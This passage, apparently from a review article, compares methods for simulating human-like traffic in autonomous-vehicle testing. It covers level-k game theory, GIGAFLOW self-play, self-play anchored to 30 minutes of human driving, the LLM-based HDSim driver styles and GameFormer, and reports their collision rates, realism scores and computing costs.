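Level-k limits this kind of drift by stopping two or three steps from a hand-written rule. But it doesn't guarantee human conventions either, since the level-2 merging driver in the same game also pushes in front of main-road traffic. The advantage is that a developer can trace this behaviour to the level-0 rule and change it.

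### A billion miles of practice

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest self-play experiment, Apple's GIGAFLOW. It simulates up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 worlds at once. One policy controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and learns from all of them. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. It costs under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

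Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used no human driving data. To get varied drivers, they gave each one randomly chosen reward weights, so some are cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy takes its own driver's weights as input but not other drivers' weights, so it has to cope with neighbours without being given their goals. They also had up to 5% of drivers sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. These measures make it harder for the policy to rely on other drivers behaving as it does.

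The trained policy beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. In one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on real traffic, and the researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and its own fault. When driving among copies of itself, it covered more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. But for this test, the researchers set every driver to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion. The result shows that the policy is skilled and consistent, but it doesn't show that human traffic would be as safe.

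The evidence that GIGAFLOW drives like people is weaker. Its realism score was 0.62, higher than several models trained on recordings but lower than the best ones. The researchers gained 0.02 of that by adding small random errors to the simulated positions, to mimic the sensor noise in the recordings. This didn't change the driving decisions, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may have little to do with how people drive.

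Others may also find the result hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues took the same broad approach, but their model was a tenth of the size, and their better policy was trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. On one benchmark it scored 29 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. Some of the shortfall came from differences between their training rules and the benchmark's. Their simulated drivers also learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by crossing into the oncoming lane, which the stop line didn't reach.

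The randomised rewards produced different kinds of drivers. In Tartu, the drivers who cared least about collisions were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a driver. But a wide range of drivers isn't necessarily a realistic mix. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the GIGAFLOW setting that changed paths most was a driver's preference for the left or right side of the lane. Recordings of real driving would be needed to show how common each style is.

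### Half an hour of human driving

A small amount of human data can steer self-play towards conventions that people share. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried this in 2024 with a slow simulator and only 200 scenes. The larger follow-up by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trains a network called the anchor to imitate a sample of recorded driving. It then freezes the anchor and runs self-play with an added penalty:

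loss = ordinary self-play loss + λ · KL(anchor‖policy)

Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time in a given situation. A policy that yields half the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37, while one that yields 1% of the time has a divergence of about 3.8. The factor λ sets the weight of this penalty. If two conventions earn the same reward, even a light penalty can determine which one the policy learns, which may be why so little data is enough.

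Cornelisse and colleagues tested their drivers on 10,000 scenes that they hadn't used in training, with replayed human traffic around them. They compared them with pure self-play and with a version of SMART:

| Driver | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure self-play** | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| **Self-play with anchor** | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
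| **SMART** | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but cars left the road more than twice as often, so the share of drivers who reached their goal without doing either stayed at about 97%. The anchor improved driving style more clearly. Drivers trained by self-play alone rushed, finishing in 38 steps on average, while anchored drivers took 64 steps, kept larger gaps, gave way more and had milder crashes. More human data did not raise the realism score further.

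The 30 minutes cover only the demonstrations. Training also used maps, starting positions and destinations from recordings, though these are easier to collect. Because replayed cars can't react, the test shows that the simulated drivers fit in with what people did, but it doesn't show whether people would respond well to them.

Researchers disagree about how strongly self-play should be anchored to human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) guides self-play with a much larger model trained on recordings, which is slower but represents human driving in more detail. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation losses tie drivers to recorded behaviour when they could explore beyond it. That concern is fair for the ego vehicle, which should ideally drive better than people, but surrounding drivers are meant to stay close to human behaviour.

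### Drivers who misjudge what they see

*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes HDSim, a system that gives simulated drivers human failings by changing what they perceive. A language model writes a description of a driver, who might be aggressive, drunk or distracted. It then turns the description into short programs that edit the overhead image an ordinary driving model uses to steer the car. An aggressive driver sees the car ahead as further away than it is, and a drunk one sees straight lane markings as curved. The driving model needs no retraining.

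One driving system's score fell by 55% when these drivers were aggressive, by 22% when they were cautious and by 37% when their styles were mixed. Another system's score fell by 67.6%, the result that matches Li, Wu and colleagues' claim that HDSim uncovers up to 68% more failures. But the score combines distance completed with penalties for mistakes, so it isn't a count of failures.

To test HDSim's realism, five people labelled 3,901 recorded trajectories by driving style, and classifiers were trained on their labels. The classifiers scored about 98 out of 100 at recognising HDSim's aggressive and cautious drivers, but 73 for fatigued drivers and 45 for distracted ones. This shows that some of the styles resemble what people would call aggressive or cautious driving, but the test doesn't measure how often such drivers appear on real roads. HDSim's language model runs only three to six times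 per route, but with 30 cars, each simulation step still takes about four times as long as with rule-based traffic.

### The same questions for each

| | Level-k | Imitation | Self-play | Self-play with anchor | HDSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human driving data** | Little or none | Days to weeks | None | 30 minutes | None for the styles |
| **Basis for reacting to a new ego vehicle** | Reward | Patterns in recordings | Reward | Reward and recordings | The underlying driving model |
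| **Source of variety** | A few levels | Random draws from recorded behaviour | Random reward weights | None deliberately added | Written styles |
| **What people can inspect** | Level-0 rule, reward, beliefs about others | Very little | Reward | Reward and demonstrations | Style and edited view |
| **Reported computing cost** | 1 to 20 hours of training per level | Large models are slow to run | Under 10 days on eight processors | 15 hours on one processor | Four times that of rules per step |
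| **Best evidence of realism** | Recorded choices on two highways | Highest realism scores | Middling realism scores | Better scores than pure self-play | Recognisable styles |

Rahmani and colleagues make the best case for level-k. They present it as a controlled range of drivers, from those who follow a simple habit to those who think several steps ahead, and say it arguably matches the variety of real drivers better than perfect rationality does. A tester can say exactly what a level-2 driver expects of others, whereas it is hard to tell what expectations, if any, a driver simulated with SMART has.

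They also list weaknesses of game-theoretic models in general. Small changes to the reward can turn a driver who yields into an aggressive one, and even models of limited rationality may not account for distraction, confusion or rule-breaking. Alternatives to level-k models already include some of these lapses. HDSim has distracted drivers, and GIGAFLOW trains among drivers who fail to see other cars. A level-k driver misjudges what other people will do but normally sees any car in plain view.

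There is a strong case that newer methods have overtaken level-k for everyday traffic. Models trained on recordings have been tested for realism on a demanding public benchmark, and self-play drivers crash far less often than any level-k driver in the earlier sections. But the self-play drivers also had far more practice, so the difference in crash rates can't be attributed to method alone. The level-k drivers on the simulated slip road had at most 1,100 miles of practice each, while GIGAFLOW had about 900,000 times as much. A level-k driver with that much practice might also crash very rarely, at least in the traffic it trained in.

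Reaching that scale would be harder with level-k, because the usual procedure trains only the ego vehicle, while every car in GIGAFLOW contributes experience to the policy. On Albaba and Yildiz's ring, 125 of the 126 cars contributed none. Developers could train several learners on the same road, but those learners would then meet each other as well as drivers from the level below, which would move the method towards self-play.

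Level-k models still have an advantage for studying how people act on what they expect other drivers to do, such as how they would exploit an autonomous car that always brakes for turning traffic. Recordings made before the car's release can't show this. A self-play developer could freeze the car's software and train other drivers against it, but that would effectively be a level-k step.

### Levels inside a predictor

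GameFormer, a 2023 model, predicts the path of every road user in a scene by combining level-k structure with learning from recordings. Its first stage forecasts each road user's path without using its forecasts for the others. Each later stage revises every path in response to the previous stage's forecasts, as a level-k player responds to the level below. Every stage learns from recorded outcomes, not just from a reward.

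This removes the need for a hand-written level-0 rule and lets the recordings influence how road users respond to each other. But the stages are no longer best responses. A later stage may improve a forecast just by adding another round of correction, so a driver whose path needed three stages was not necessarily thinking three steps ahead. Adding levels also doesn't by itself enable a model to predict how people would react to an unfamiliar ego vehicle, and Rahmani and colleagues class GameFormer with forecasting models that share this weakness.

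Another hybrid would still train each level as a best response to the one below, but with a penalty for straying too far from recorded driving. CHARMS is similar, but it applies the recordings after level-k training ends, so its drivers can't practise in traffic while they learn to drive more like humans. If the penalty applied from the start, drivers could learn to avoid crashes and follow human conventions at the same time.
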